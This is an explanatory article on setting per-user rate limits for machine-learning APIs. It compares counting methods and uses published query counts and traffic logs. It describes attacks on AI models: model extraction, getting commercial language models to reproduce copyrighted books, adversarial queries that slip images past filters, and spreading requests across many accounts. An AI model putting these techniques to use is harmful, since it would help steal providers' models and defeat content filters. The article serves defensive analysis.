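# Rate limits for machine-learning APIs, set per authenticated user from legitimate usage

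## What a per-customer rate limit is and what it protects

A rate limit caps how much one client can ask of an online service in a given period. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes rate limiting as widespread. Companies sell access to machine-learning models through an application programming interface (API), which receives requests from a customer's software and returns the model's answers. They set most of their limits per customer. Such a limit keeps one customer's traffic from overwhelming the servers. It can also slow a customer who wants answers in bulk for a bad purpose, such as building an unauthorised copy of the model. How much it slows them depends on how high the provider sets the limit and whom it counts as one customer.

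### One request, from key to refusal

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort its reviews into complaints and praise. For each review, the shop's program sends a web (HTTP) request containing the model's name, the review text and, in a header line, an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer. In the sample call in OpenAI's developer guide *Rate limits*, the key follows "Authorization: Bearer". The server looks up the key and returns an error if it finds no match. Otherwise, it compares the customer's usage so far with their limit.

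If the request fits within the limit, the server adds it to the count, runs the model and sends back the answer. It may also send the limit and the number of requests remaining, so that the shop's program can pace its requests. In OpenAI's sample values, the limit is 60 requests and 59 remain.

When a request would exceed the customer's limit, the server returns status code 429, "Too Many Requests", without running the model. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the code for a user who has sent too many requests in a given time, and allows the server to add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. At OpenAI, retrying immediately does not help because failed requests also count toward the per-minute limit. OpenAI returns a 503 instead when the model has more traffic than it can handle, regardless of who sent it. Nottingham and Fielding warn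 that a server under attack uses resources to send each 429, and that it may do better to drop the connection.

Their standard leaves it to each service to decide how to identify the user and how to count.

### Whom the server counts

The *principal* is the party whose requests the server counts. When visitors do not log in, the server can identify them by little more than their network address. A model API also has the key, which is usually the lowest level of a hierarchy. The key belongs to a project (Anthropic calls it a "workspace"), which a customer sets up to separate, for example, a test version from the live product. The project belongs to an account, which a person or firm opens with an email address and perhaps a payment card. A larger customer groups its people and projects under an organisation, which gets one bill. For someone who signs up alone, the account and organisation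 are effectively the same.

Providers count usage at different levels of this hierarchy. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, limits apply to the organisation, and the customer can set lower ones for each workspace. OpenAI counts by organisation and by project, not by individual user. Google counts requests to its Gemini models by project, not by key, so a second key in the same project draws on the same allowance.

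When limits apply at several levels, a request has to pass all of them. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000. This leaves at least 10,000 for the rest of the organisation, however much that workspace uses. The organisation's limit still applies if the workspace limits add up to more than 40,000.

A customer may have users of its own whom the provider never sees. If a shop puts a chat assistant on its website, thousands of visitors reach the model through the shop's one key, and the provider counts them as one customer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to limit each of their own users by the day, week or month, with a hard cap or a manual review for those who go over.

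### What the server counts

The simplest unit for a rate limit is the request. But language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word. The model processes every input token and then computes the output one token at a time, so the server's work grows with the number of tokens. Labelling a one-line review and summarising a long contract each count as one request, though the second may take hundreds of times as much computation.

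Providers therefore cap several quantities at once, and a customer is limited by whichever cap they reach first. The lowest of Anthropic's three published sets of standard limits allows a Claude Opus 5.5 customer 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A customer who used all three allowances in full would average 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens per request. If each request instead contained a 100,000-token document, the customer would reach the input cap after 20 requests, or 0.5% of the request cap.

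These units follow the provider's costs, which can differ from the number of answers a customer receives. At Anthropic, input tokens cached from an earlier request are billed at a fraction of the price and don't count towards the input limit. If 80% of a customer's input is cached, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute lets through 10 million. This rule most benefits customers who send the same long instructions with every question, who may be honest businesses or people collecting answers to train a rival model. For a language model, output tokens are the closest measure of how much such a collector obtains.

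A server can also cap simultaneous requests, those it has accepted but not yet finished. Polli and colleagues include these among the units in their draft. This cap protects the servers' memory and processors well but only loosely limits the total number of requests. A customer with ten requests in progress gets 2 answers a second if each takes five seconds, and 20 a second if each takes half a second.

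The remaining unit is money. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2026) describes counting rules that range from one unit per request to weights that reflect the cost of processing. A spending limit is a weighted rule whose weights are the listed prices. Google allows $10 of spending in any ten minutes on its lowest paid tier, and advises customers who hit the limit to send shorter contexts or ask for shorter outputs. Anthropic caps spending on its "Start" tier at $500 per calendar month. Once a customer reaches the cap, requests fail until the next month begins or the customer obtains a higher limit.

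### Windows and buckets

A rate limit counts requests over a set period. With a *fixed window*, the server keeps one counter per principal and resets it to zero at regular times. Google's daily request allowance, for example, resets at midnight Pacific time. This method takes little memory and computation, but it allows bursts around each reset. In an example from Vercel, a web-hosting company, a client limited to 5 requests a minute sends 5 at 2:00:59 and 5 more at 2:01:00. The server allows all ten, even though they arrive within about two seconds.

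A *sliding window* always covers the last minute. To do this exactly, the server must store the time of every request, which takes a lot of memory when limits are large and periods are long. An approximation needs only the request counts for the previous and current minutes. Desgats gives an example in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, which describes the approach at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. The limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. The sliding minute still covers 45 seconds, or three quarters, of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and the next request would exceed the limit. The formula assumes that the 42 requests were evenly spaced. Desgats reports that it led to a wrong decision for 0.003%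 of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources.

Anthropic uses a *token bucket*, in which the tokens are permits to make requests, not pieces of text. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at *r* permits a second. Each request takes one permit, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A customer who has been inactive long enough for the bucket to fill can send *b* requests at once, and after that only as fast as the bucket refills. If some requests use more resources than others, the server can require more permits for them.

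The bucket gives a firm bound. Over any period of *t* seconds, the permits that a principal spends can only come from those in the bucket at the start, at most *b*, and those that arrive during the period, at most *r·t*. So the principal gets no more than

b + r·t

requests in time *t*. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, an internet standard for network traffic, lays down the same bound for data sent "over all time periods", and the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves it.

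With a refill rate r of 2 requests per second and a burst size b of 20, a customer who starts with a full bucket can make at most 22 requests in one second, 40 in ten seconds, 140 in a minute, 7,220 in an hour and 172,820 in a day. The burst accounts for a seventh of the minute's total and about 0.01% of the day's. An empty bucket refills in ten seconds if the customer makes no requests.

The table compares this bucket with two windows of 120 requests a minute. All three allow 2 requests a second in the long run.

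| Most requests one principal can get | Fixed window | Exact sliding window | Token bucket (r = 2, b = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in any 2 seconds | 240 | 120 | 24 |
| in any minute | 240 | 120 | 140 |
| in any 24 hours | 172,920 | 172,800 | 172,820 |

The methods differ by a factor of ten over two seconds, which matters a great deal for a server, but by less than 0.1% over a day. The choice of algorithm therefore hardly matters to a user who wants many answers and can wait, because the long-run rate is what limits them.

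A provider that wants to limit total requests also needs a cap over a long period. Polli and colleagues' draft gives the example of two rules, 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. The per-minute rule alone would allow 144,000 requests a day, 144 times the daily cap. The daily rule alone would let a client send all 1,000 in one second. The draft therefore recommends combining a short window with a long one, and the textbook chapter similarly uses two buckets, a shallow one for the peak rate and a deeper one for the average.

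### What the limit is for

OpenAI says its limits protect against misuse, give everyone fair access and manage the load on its infrastructure. Google gives similar reasons for its request and token limits, and adds that its spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges. Anthropic mentions abuse, unintentional overspending and the fair distribution of resources. "Abuse" is a broad term here. OpenAI's example is an attacker who floods the API to overload it, and a limit that keeps the servers up already deals with that.

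Other attacks put no strain on the servers and still need many answers:

- Model extraction builds a copy of a model, or recovers part of it, from its answers. Distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another, is legitimate with the owner's permission and a form of extraction without it.
- Training-data extraction sends prompts until the model reproduces passages of the text on which its developer trained it, which may include private data.
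- Query-based adversarial attacks alter an input little by little, guided by the model's answers, until the model gets it wrong, for instance until a filter lets a forbidden image through.
- Running up a victim's costs means sending requests for which somebody else pays, with a stolen key or through the victim's own public application.

In the last of these, the principal is the victim, and a spending limit on the victim's own account provides the protection. In the others, the principal is the attacker, and the harm grows with the number of answers. A server recovers soon after a flood stops, but someone copying a model keeps every answer. Under the bound b + r·t, a provider worried about overload therefore has to watch b and r, while one worried about copying has to watch r·t over weeks.

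The two worries lead to different ways of choosing the number. If a service has 2,000 customers and its servers can handle 100 requests a second from any one of them, its engineers could set the cap at 100, which would be a *capacity limit*. They could instead use the logs to find how much legitimate customers request on ordinary and busy days, and set the cap a little above that. This would be a *usage-derived limit*, and the record of legitimate traffic behind it is the *baseline*. A capacity limit can stay the same until the servers change, whatever the customers do. A usage-derived limit may be far lower, and it will sometimes stop an honest customer who has an unusual day.

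Providers seldom say which method they used to set their published limits. Anthropic writes that its limits aim to prevent abuse "while minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns", which suggests that it considers usage to some extent, but it does not publish how it calculates them. It does give a rule for what it calls ramp limits: an organisation's ramp limit for a model is its own highest use per minute in the recent past plus a fixed step, and it rises with use until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. OpenAI has a comparable rule of thumb that traffic above a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which still allows it to grow fivefold in an hour.

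Ramp limits are based on the usage of the same user they restrict, so someone trying to copy the model can raise their own limit by gradually increasing their usage. A baseline taken from many legitimate customers is much harder for one attacker to shift.

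## Why a limit set at serving capacity does not protect

The token-bucket bound, b + r·t, gives the most requests that one principal can make in a given time. An attacker starts from the other end, with a number of answers to collect, and wants to know how long that will take. Suppose the attack needs N answers and the attacker sends requests through k principals, each under a limit of L requests per unit of time. If bursts are small, the k principals together get at most k·L·T answers in time T. The attack can finish only when this product reaches N, so the shortest time it can take is

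T = N / (k·L)

In the earlier example, the service has 2,000 customers and a capacity limit of 100 requests a second. If one customer with a single key wants 100,000 answers, the attack takes 100,000 / 100 = 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The limit would allow this customer 8.64 million requests a day, so the attack uses 1.2% of the daily allowance. With ten keys, each with its own counter, it would take 100 seconds.

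Halving the capacity limit to 50 requests a second would delay the attacker by only another 17 minutes. To make the same attack last 30 days, the provider would have to cap the customer at 3,333 requests a day, or about one every 26 seconds. The capacity limit is some 2,600 times higher than that.

Attacks take a similar time under the published limits on commercial language models. Anthropic's lowest set of standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 requests a minute, so collecting 100,000 answers takes 25 minutes. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, the cap of 400,000 output tokens a minute applies first and the attack takes a little over four hours. The $500 cap on spending per calendar month on Anthropic's Start tier may well be the bigger obstacle, since it stops the attack before 100,000 answers if they cost more than half a cent each on average.

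The formula ignores the burst. With the burst included, the exact time is (N/k − b) / L, so the limit adds no delay when N ≤ k·b. A customer may use up a daily cap all at once, so the cap does not slow an attack that fits within one day's allowance.

An attack also cannot run faster than the server. If each answer takes s seconds and c requests are in progress at once, N requests take at least N·s/c seconds. The slower of the rate limit and the server therefore determines how long the attack takes.

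### How many requests published attacks needed

In the best-known early experiments, the server's response time limited how fast a model could be copied. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted models for customers, and then copied them by sending inputs and reading the predictions. Two Amazon models took 650 queries in 70 seconds and 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Two BigML models took 1,150 queries in about ten minutes and 4,013 in 35 minutes. All four copies matched the original on every input tested. Amazon's service needed about a tenth of a second per query and BigML's about half a second, which accounts for nearly all of the time. No attack went much above ten requests a second, so a cap of 100 a second would not have slowed any of them. At Google's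 minimum price for such predictions at the time, $0.50 per 1,000, 1,485 queries would have cost 74 cents.

The counts are low because the models were simple and the answers were detailed. The Amazon models were logistic regressions, which compute a probability from d input values using d + 1 fixed numbers. Each query that returns the probability to many decimal places gives one equation in those numbers, so about d + 1 queries can recover them. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted class, some models took up to 100 times as many queries. Even 100 times 1,485 queries would take only about 25 minutes at 100 requests a second.

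A large neural network has too many internal numbers to solve for this way, but an attacker can instead train a second network to imitate its answers. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested one such attack, Knockoff nets, and the 100,000 answers in the running example come from their design. They built five image classifiers for subjects including bird species, traffic signs and eye disease. They sent each one the same 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, and trained a copy on the replies. The copies were 0.75 to 0.97 times as accurate as the originals. The traffic-sign copy scored 94.8% against the original's 98.1%, though ImageNet has no traffic-sign categories. The eye-disease copy did worst, with 53.5% against 71.1%.

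Atli and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send any number of queries. This assumption is common in this research, and a rate limit removes it. They also found that the attack weakened when the service returned only a class label rather than all the class probabilities, when the copy's architecture differed from the original's, and when the photographs were less varied. As a defence, they trained a filter to recognise images unlike those the service was built for, which caught up to 99% of the attacker's queries. But an attacker who could get images of the same kind as the training data passed the filter and could also make a better copy.

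In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission. This layer is a table of numbers that converts the model's internal state into a score for each token it could write next. Recovering it took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4 for a small model called ada. For babbage, which is twice as wide, it took fewer than 40 million queries and cost $12. They estimated that the attack on a version of GPT-3.5 would take up to 400 million queries and cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not carry it out. Finding only the width of the layer took about a tenth as many queries.

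At these prices, money is little obstacle to copying the smaller models, and how long the attack takes depends largely on the rate limit. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues measured an attack's duration by the number of queries. At 100 requests a second, one key would collect 20 million answers in 2.3 days and 400 million in 46 days. The layer is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They wanted to show that it was possible to extract exact information from a commercial language model.

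Attackers copy a language model's abilities by training a smaller model on its written answers, and recent experiments have used far fewer requests. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of making such a copy. The target was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, and the copy started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 1,000 queries each, the six copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six standard tests. The paper also tested four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. As the number grew, one copy improved slightly in accuracy, one stayed about the same, and two got worse.

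The smaller Llama could already answer many of the test questions, so its scores do not measure how much it learned from the larger one. The tests also covered only public multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, a narrow part of what customers pay for. The results therefore do not establish that 1,000 answers are enough to copy a language model. Still, 10,000 requests take 100 seconds at the capacity limit, and an attacker who wants only one narrow skill may not need more.

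Training-data extraction can take even fewer requests. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to get four commercial models to reproduce published books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began to do so at the first direct request. For the first Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 took 5,179. Further requests brought the share of the novel recovered to 95.8% for Claude, in long, nearly word-for-word passages, and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. At 100 requests a second, even the 5,179 attempts take less than a minute.

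The number of queries an attack needs has fallen most steeply for query-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the original Boundary Attack, which used only the classifier's decision, needed over 100,000 queries to find a minimal change to an image, and later methods cut this to between 100 and 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports tests in which Square Attack needed an average of 221 queries, and a median of 31, to fool a standard classifier. For the hardest 5% of images, the average was 2,779. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for budgets below 100 queries that needs only the top label, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods, including on commercial services.

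These query counts are each for a single image. Getting a thousand different images past a filter at 221 queries each takes 221,000 queries.

### Small, bulk and very large attacks

To compare these counts, suppose the service with 2,000 customers could choose a usage-derived limit between 1,000 and 10,000 requests a day. The table gives the shortest time one key needs under the capacity limit, if the server keeps up, and how many days' allowance the attack uses under each daily cap.

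| Attack | Source | Requests | At 100 a second | Days' allowance at 10,000 a day | Days' allowance at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter one image (average) | *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* | 221 | 2 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Copy a simple model | Tramèr and colleagues | 1,485 | 15 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Get GPT-4.1 to begin a book | Ahmed and colleagues | 5,179 | 52 seconds | 1 | 6 |
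| Copy an image classifier | Atli and colleagues | 100,000 | 17 minutes | 10 | 100 |
| Recover the last layer of ada | Carlini and colleagues | under 20 million | 2.3 days | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Recover the last layer of GPT-3.5 (estimate) | Carlini and colleagues | under 400 million | 46 days | 40,000 | 400,000 |

Small attacks need no more requests than an ordinary customer sends in a day, so any limit that honest customers would tolerate does little to stop them. A shop that sorts its reviews with a model may send 1,485 requests in a morning, about as many as it takes to copy a simple model. A cap of 50 requests a day would stretch the copying to 30 days, but it would also cut the shop off after 50 reviews.

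*Bulk attacks* need more answers than most customers use in a day, but few enough that one account can collect them quickly under a capacity limit. A usage-derived limit has its greatest effect on these attacks. It lengthens the one in the running example from 17 minutes to 10 or 100 days, with no change to the servers.

Very large attacks are already too big for one account. Extracting ada's last layer takes 20 million requests. Even at the capacity limit of 100 requests per second, one key would need days to send them, and under a cap of 10,000 a day it would need five and a half years. The attacker therefore has to raise k, the number of accounts, and Anthropic has reported campaigns of a similar total size that ran through thousands of accounts. With 1,000 accounts each sending 10,000 requests a day, the attack takes two days. The limit on each account then matters less than how easily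 one person can open 1,000 accounts.

An attack can move from one of these sizes to another as methods improve. Altering one image was a bulk attack when it took 100,000 queries, but it is now a small one. A limit based on the attacks known today may not be low enough in a few years.

### When delay is worth having

A rate limit only slows an attacker down, since the attack time T is finite for any limit above zero. Whether the delay is useful depends on what can happen while the attacker waits.

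A longer attack gives the provider more time to notice it. An attack that lasts 17 minutes is usually over before an engineer has read the first alert. If the provider reviews its busiest accounts once a week, it gets about 14 chances to catch an attack that lasts 100 days, and the account will stand out because it uses its whole allowance every day. A careful attacker can stay at half the cap, but the attack then takes twice as long. The extra time doesn't help if nobody reviews the accounts, or if the requests look too ordinary for a reviewer to notice.

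The attack may become too expensive. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of principals that an attacker needs in order to finish within a time T:

k = N / (L·T)

An attacker who wants 100,000 answers within a day needs one account under the capacity limit, 10 under a cap of 10,000 answers a day, and 100 under a cap of 1,000. A lower cap therefore makes a fast attack more expensive, but only slightly if accounts cost almost nothing.

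The model may also change. Ahmed and colleagues limited their experiments to about a month because commercial systems change. By 29 November 2025, about three months after they began, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. Yet when their disclosure period ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the four systems. A model change would most disrupt an attack like that of Carlini and colleagues, which needs all the answers to come from the same set of weights. It would be less disruptive to someone training an imitation model, who can combine answers from two versions and may even benefit if the newer one is better.

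Delaying an attacker helps little when the secret does not go out of date, such as a person's medical history that a model has memorised, or when a single success does the harm, such as one forbidden image getting past a filter. It also does not stop a patient attacker whom nobody is watching. But for a business that sells access to a model whose lead over competitors lasts a few months, a delay of 100 days may protect most of what it has to lose.

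### Making each answer reveal less

The provider can try to raise N against small attacks by making each answer reveal less. The attacker then needs more answers, so an attack that used to fit into one day takes longer.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker's *query budget*, the total number of calls to the model, from the *data budget*, the number of different prompts available. Rate limits and quotas restrict the query budget. The data budget depends on how hard it is to find or write good prompts. An attacker with 25,000 prompts and a much larger query budget can send every prompt many times, so N in the formula has to count all calls, including repeats.

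The simplest way to reveal less about a model is to return less of its output. Many providers used to return the model's probability for each likely next token, but have since restricted this because of extraction. Libon and colleagues add that OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning its o-series models produce before answering, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Summaries also reduce waiting time, so protection may not be the only motive.

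The attack by Carlini and colleagues depended on two such features: the token probabilities and *logit bias*, a setting that lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use both at once, so the researchers suggested forbidding the combination. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. These changes addressed the attack more directly than a lower request limit could have, but they make the APIs less useful to honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to keep a model's output in a required format.

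Carlini and colleagues also considered a rate limit on logit bias for each prompt. To enforce it, the provider would have to remember every customer's queries. An attacker could divide one prompt's queries among several accounts, a form of Sybil attack. To catch this, the provider would have to pool the records of all its users, which would create a privacy risk.

A provider can also return the same kind of answer but make it less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose doing so only for accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious, as a middle course between full service and a ban. Caliber is for models that choose among fixed options and return a score for each. It adds random noise to those scores, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². The amount of noise that ruins one model's answers barely affects another's, so the method first measures the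 typical gap S between a model's highest and second-highest scores, and then works with the ratio

v = σ² / S²

When the noise is expressed this way, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for every model tested. A provider can therefore choose a target, such as 75% of normal accuracy, and read the required noise off the curve. Across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, measured accuracy was within 1.1% of the target on average.

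An attacker can send the same query M times and average the replies, which reduces the variance of the noise from v to v/M. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other way of combining the replies does better. An attacker therefore needs at least v/v′ queries to reduce the variance on one input to a tolerable level v′. The proof covers only the recovery of scores for a single input. Training a copy on many inputs averages out some of the noise by itself, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the copy recovered about 40% of the accuracy that the noise had removed from the original model's answers.

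The remaining protection was measured by attacking an image classifier with 25,000 images it had not seen. Without noise, the copy of the classifier was 60.5% accurate. The table gives the results at the 75% setting and the time each attack would take under two limits.

| Queries per image | Requests in all | Copy's accuracy | One key at 100 a second | One key at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
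| 1 | 25,000 | 50.0% | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| 2 | 50,000 | 54.3% | 8 minutes | 5 days |
| 4 | 100,000 | 56.9% | 17 minutes | 10 days |
| 8 | 200,000 | 59.2% | 33 minutes | 20 days |
| 16 | 400,000 | 60.4% | 67 minutes | 40 days |

An attacker needs 16 times as many queries to get an almost clean copy, and four to eight times as many to get a usable one. The 16-fold increase lengthens the attack from four minutes to about an hour under the capacity limit, which is no protection, and from three days to 40 under the daily cap. Wang and colleagues describe Caliber as a way to raise the attacker's costs, not to shut the attacker out, and recommend combining it with rate limits or monitoring of query volume.

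Caliber can also tie the noise to the input, so the same question always gets the same wrong scores. Averaging 16 identical replies then did not improve the attacker's copy, which stayed at 50.3%. According to the paper, a determined attacker would probably get round this by sending slightly altered versions of each question.

They also tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The attacker trained three smaller models on its scores for 12,042 questions. Without noise, these models gained 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. At the 75% noise setting, the two larger ones gained nothing, while the smallest still gained 2.3 points. The test had 2,000 questions, and they treat the smaller differences between noise settings as a trend, not as separate findings.

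At the 75% setting, noise changed the chosen answer on 39% of the multiple-choice questions. An honest firm that the detector flagged by mistake would get these noisy answers until someone lifted the flag, and might not realise why its results had become worse. Wang and colleagues call for a way to appeal, and want providers to keep the method out of safety-critical uses.

If a multiplier of 16 held for other attacks, an attack that needs 1,000 answers would need 16,000, which is more than either daily cap allows. But an adversarial attack that uses only the top label does not need the scores, and a provider cannot make the label less reliable without giving honest customers wrong answers. Free text has a similar problem, because the text is what customers buy. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that alter a language model's written answers so that copies learn less from them. One suppressed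 a single extraction method but hardly affected two others, another had similarly mixed effects, and the third weakened the copies more consistently but only modestly.

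## What records of real traffic show about legitimate use

Setting a rate limit from legitimate usage requires data on how much legitimate users send, and most providers keep that data private. A few have published anonymised logs or statistics, mainly to help engineers design faster servers. These records can serve as a baseline for per-user limits only if they identify which user sent each request. *BurstGPT* (2024), a widely used early record, covers 5.29 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it has no user identifiers, so it cannot show how much each customer requests.

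Two much larger records do identify the sender. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed logs from Model Studio, through which Alibaba sells access to models. They counted by client, which could be one person or an application with many users. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released records of a year's requests to Chutes, a platform that runs public models and its customers' private ones. Each request has an anonymised user identifier.

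Two further records help with questions that these leave open. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies traffic on a global marketplace for models. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collects session logs from coding agents, which are programs that write and test software by repeatedly calling a language model.

| Record | Source of the requests | Period | Requests | Senders |
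|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Alibaba's Model Studio, 12 models | four months | 3.54 billion | clients (2,412 in a sample for one model) |
| Nixon and colleagues | Chutes, 9,174 models | April 2025 to April 2026 | 6.12 billion | 314,970 users |
| Zhang and colleagues | global marketplace, 57 models | four months | 1.48 billion | not identified |
| Zhu and colleagues | the agents Claude Code and Codex | September 2025 to June 2026 | 357,161 | 43 developers |

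### A few customers send most of the requests

Xiang and colleagues examined 48 hours of requests to the cheapest general-purpose model in their study. The model had 2,412 clients, and 29 of them sent 90% of the requests.

The model received 767 million requests in a month, or about 25.6 million a day. If the 48 hours were typical, the average client sent 10,600 requests a day. But the 29 largest clients averaged about 793,000 each, roughly 75 times the overall average, while the other 2,383 averaged about 1,070, roughly a tenth of it.

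This makes it hard to choose one limit for everybody. A daily limit equal to the average would stop a typical large client after 19 minutes, while small clients could send ten times their normal traffic. A limit of 793,000 requests would cover a typical large client but allow small ones about 740 times what they use. The attacker in the running example, who wants 100,000 answers, would need only an eighth of one day's allowance. A provider does better to base the limit on a percentile of client traffic, but the 29 large clients are 1.2% of all clients, so even the 99th percentile falls among them.

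A few clients also send a large share of the requests to other models, though the proportions differ. Ten of the 25,913 clients of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, sent half the requests. Xiang and colleagues call this less skewed because the top clients account for a smaller share of the total. But the ten sent, on average, about 2,600 times as many requests each as the other clients did, a wider gap than for the cheaper model.

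On Chutes, 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests over the year, an average of about 19,400 per user, or 53 a day. This average does not describe a typical user. Nixon and colleagues found that most users sent relatively few requests to a small number of models, while a small share sent a great many. The daily average is also calculated over the whole year for every user, even one who joined a month before the end.

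The paper does not report percentiles for requests per user, but *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) covers three separate hours of the same trace in more detail. In each hour, the ten largest accounts sent 77% to 87% of the requests. The busiest account sent up to 410,049 requests in an hour, or about 114 a second, which would exceed even the capacity limit in the running example.

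Khilar counted an account as active if it sent at least ten requests in a given hour. In the two hours for which the paper gives a breakdown, roughly 70% of active accounts sent between 10 and 30 requests. An account that sent 30 requests every hour would take a year and a half to match what the largest account sent in a single hour.

### Bursts

Each customer's traffic also varies from one moment to the next. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between requests, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. It is 1 when requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and higher when they come in clusters. It was often above 1 for the general-purpose models. Traffic to a role-playing model stayed even all day, probably because people typed most of the requests, whereas programs sent requests to the general-purpose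 models in batches.

They also followed the four largest clients of the cheapest model for the 48 hours. The clients' burstiness and request lengths stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests went up and down. Similarly, a large client of an image model sent images of almost exactly the same size for 24 hours, but about nine hours in, it began sending far more of them, enough to raise the load on the whole model.

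These large customers' request rates varied more than any other feature of their traffic. If the same holds elsewhere, a sudden rise in requests from a large customer is weak evidence of abuse, and a change in the kind of request may be a better warning sign. However, the data cover only a handful of clients over one or two days, and small customers may be much less regular.

Zhang and colleagues measured bursts by the share of each hour's requests that arrived in its busiest 5% of seconds, or 180 seconds. The share was nearly 9.5% for the steadiest group of models. For small models, with under 10 billion parameters, it reached 15% to 18% at some times of day. The request rate in those seconds was therefore roughly two to three and a half times the hourly average.

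Those figures combine all customers' requests, and the customers' separate bursts partly cancel out, so a single customer's traffic is probably more uneven. A per-second limit must be several times a customer's average rate to avoid interrupting ordinary work. In a token bucket, the burst size b allows these short peaks. A daily limit can be closer to normal use because it doesn't depend on when in the day requests arrive.

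### How use changes over a year

The Chutes trace is long enough to show how quickly a baseline goes out of date. Daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and fell into early 2026. The number of models in use each day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before dropping back. DeepSeek's models dominated at first, but other models later took some of their share.

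Totals rise when more customers join, so they do not show whether each customer's use changed. Two other measurements come closer to showing this. The typical time between a user's requests fell towards early 2026, which Nixon and colleagues think may be partly due to agents. Users who joined later also tended to send longer inputs.

Answers, on the other hand, became shorter. The median input stayed in the thousands of tokens all year, while the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under 100. As answers shrink, a fixed limit on output tokens allows more of them. For example, a limit of 300,000 output tokens a day lets a customer collect 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, or 3,000 answers of 100 tokens each.

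Drift also varies with model size. Zhang and colleagues compared request patterns in consecutive five-minute periods and found the largest changes for models under 10 billion parameters and small changes for the biggest models they studied. They attribute this to price, since small models are cheap enough for many different uses, which come and go. A provider with models of several sizes may therefore need to refresh the baselines for its smaller models more often.

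### People who type and programs that don't

Someone chatting with a model has to read each answer and think of a reply. For the reasoning model, Xiang and colleagues found that the gaps between turns in a conversation clustered around 100 seconds, though some were far longer. At that pace, a person would send 288 requests in eight hours.

Programs do not need to pause between requests. On Chutes, about half of all repeat requests from a user to the same model started within a tenth of a second of the previous one, and around 80% within ten seconds. Busy users count more heavily in these figures, so they describe the traffic as a whole rather than the typical user.

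Coding agents fall in between, because a person starts the work and a program continues it. The developer types an instruction, and the model replies with a command to run, such as a test. The agent runs it and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, one typed instruction led to 8.8 calls to the model on average. The median instruction led to one call after the first, but 10% led to 20 or more further calls, and 1% to 86 or more.

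The average instruction took 4.3 minutes, or about one call every 29 seconds. At that pace, an agent working for eight hours would make about 980 calls, more than three times as many as the person chatting. A developer running three agents at once would make about 2,900, and would reach the lower of the two daily caps considered earlier for the running example, 1,000 requests, in under three hours. That cap would not affect most people who type their own questions.

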